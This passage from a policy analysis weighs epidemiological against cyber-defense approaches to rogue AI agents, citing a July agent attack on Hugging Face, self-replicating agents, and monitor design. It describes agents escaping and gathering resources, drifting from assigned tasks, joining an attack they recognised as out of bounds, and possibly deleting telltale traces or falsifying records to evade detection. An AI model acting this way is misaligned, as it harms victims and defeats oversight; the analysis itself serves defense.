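Rogue agents may be much more uniform than influenza, whose variety is one reason its vaccine needs regular updates. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on one research model, and two agents separately came up with the idea of creating a personal mailbox on the message board, about five hours apart. Such uniformity can be a weakness, as it was in 1840s Ireland, where a single disease could destroy most of the potato crop because farmers depended heavily on one variety.

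Shared habits can make agents easier to recognize. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, describes a ransomware operation called JadePuffer whose recovered code contained long comments explaining why the agent had chosen certain databases. Human attackers rarely write such comments. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools but left distinct traces.

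These signs can disappear, though. An agent could read Trent's article and delete its comments, and anyone can modify an open-weight model.

Uniformity should help more with stopping agents. If a decoy or a planted instruction works on one copy, it will often work on the others. Suppose 1,200 agents are active and a countermeasure disables the 95% that share a model. If the remaining 60 can copy themselves and double every two days, there will be 1,200 again in about nine days. Defenders would need a second method ready for the survivors, much as doctors combine drugs to prevent resistance.

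Copies of a model can also share failures that hurt defenders. In a conspiracy of several hundred people, somebody would probably talk. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. A monitor built on the same model might tolerate the same behavior, so companies should use a different model to watch their agents.

### What depends on the Arcadia threat models

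In their Arcadia paper, Bollinger and colleagues group the ways the analogy fails under three headings: goals and context; speed, scale and attribution; and the difficulty of interpreting what an AI system does. These problems do not apply equally to the paper's two threat models.

| Problem | Agent that escapes and gathers resources | Agent that drifts from its purpose inside an institution |
|---|---|---|
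| Goals and context | Its goals may be impossible to infer, but it still needs computing power and money | The institution knows the assigned task but may not notice a gradual departure from it |
| Speed and scale | A serious problem, because it could spread within hours | Usually a minor one, because harm builds up slowly |
| Attribution | Harder as the agent moves to its own servers | Easy, because the institution deployed it |
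| Interpretation | Less important, since investigators can watch servers and payments | The central problem, because the agent's explanations sound plausible |

A drifting agent may not need to evade anyone, because people check a useful system less and less carefully, and faster alarms would not help with that. The paper cites officers who approved the output of military targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds.

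The disease template fits the drifting agent better than the cyber template does. Bollinger and colleagues call for continuous observation against a baseline, which they consider closer to epidemiology than to incident response. The cyber methods for tracing servers and payments are more useful against the escaping agent.

### Whether existing cyber defense is enough

Some commentators think rogue agents need no new system. Bonifacic's Engadget feature *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (2026) calls the threat of self-replication "less novel than it seems". Cyber Daily's *AI agents caught after break-and-enter spree!* (2026) describes the July attack as more ordinary than the headlines suggested and emphasizes that Hugging Face stopped it with its own monitoring and AI. One expert quoted by Live Science was more worried about human attackers using AI than about AI systems roaming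 the internet.

Much of this is true for companies defending against break-ins. Sabin (2026) writes in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm defenses by using the methods humans already use, only faster. Fixing known flaws and replacing exposed passwords therefore protects against both human and AI attackers.

SANS takes a middle position. Its advice builds on existing practice, but it warns that the early probing of Hugging Face produced weak signals, each too minor to escalate. It recommends using many decoys because agents cannot easily tell them from real systems. This is good advice for now, but decoys will probably work less well once agents know what to look for.

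US agencies have also chosen to extend existing methods. In October, NIST (the federal standards institute), CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

Existing defenses fall short in two situations. A victim can lock an agent out, but the agent may go on to attack somebody else, just as a hospital can protect its own wards without ending an epidemic. And if a self-sustaining agent attacks nobody, security teams have no intrusion to find. The case for new surveillance is therefore much stronger for self-sustaining agents than for the break-ins of 2026.

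### Nobody to arrest

Cyber defense also relies on measures aimed at people, such as arrests, sanctions and sometimes negotiation with ransomware gangs. None of these works on an AI agent with no owner. Cyderes, a security company, noted that the intruder at Hugging Face had no grievance and no ransom to demand.

However, the known rogue agents had operators, who can be deterred. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other developers a reason to contain their tests. Arrests have never fully stopped human attackers either, since many work from countries that will not extradite them.

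If a self-sustaining agent has no operator, the remaining option is to take away the resources it runs on. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, US authorities recovered about 64 of the 75 bitcoins the company had paid in ransom. A criminal gang can survive such a loss, but an agent that pays for all its servers from one wallet might not, though investigators would first have to find its copies and reserves.

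Unlike a virus, an agent can also respond to an argument. In July one agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But many of the agents recognized that the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds and joined it anyway. A message asking an agent to stop is easy to send, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

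### Which differences defeat a template

A difference defeats part of a template if redesign cannot save that part, and alters it if redesign can.

| Part of a template | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing detection methods in full | Agents can read them | Defeated |
| Deterring or arresting the attacker | A self-sustaining agent may have no owner | Defeated for such agents, but not for operators |
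| Verifying before acting | Agents can do damage within hours | Altered: make a reversible pause first |
| Relying on records from the affected system | Agents can falsify them | Altered: compare separate records |
| Relying on reports from those who know most | They may have built the agent | Altered: add independent sources |
| Recognizing a threat by its shared traits | Copies of a model are unusually alike | Strengthened, until someone modifies the model |

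The loss of deterrence weakens the cyber template more than the disease one, because deterrence never worked on viruses. The need for secrecy weakens the disease template more, because security companies already keep many of their detection rules private. Agents that run outside inference providers and the lack of past cases for calibration are serious problems for both templates, but better access to data could reduce these problems.
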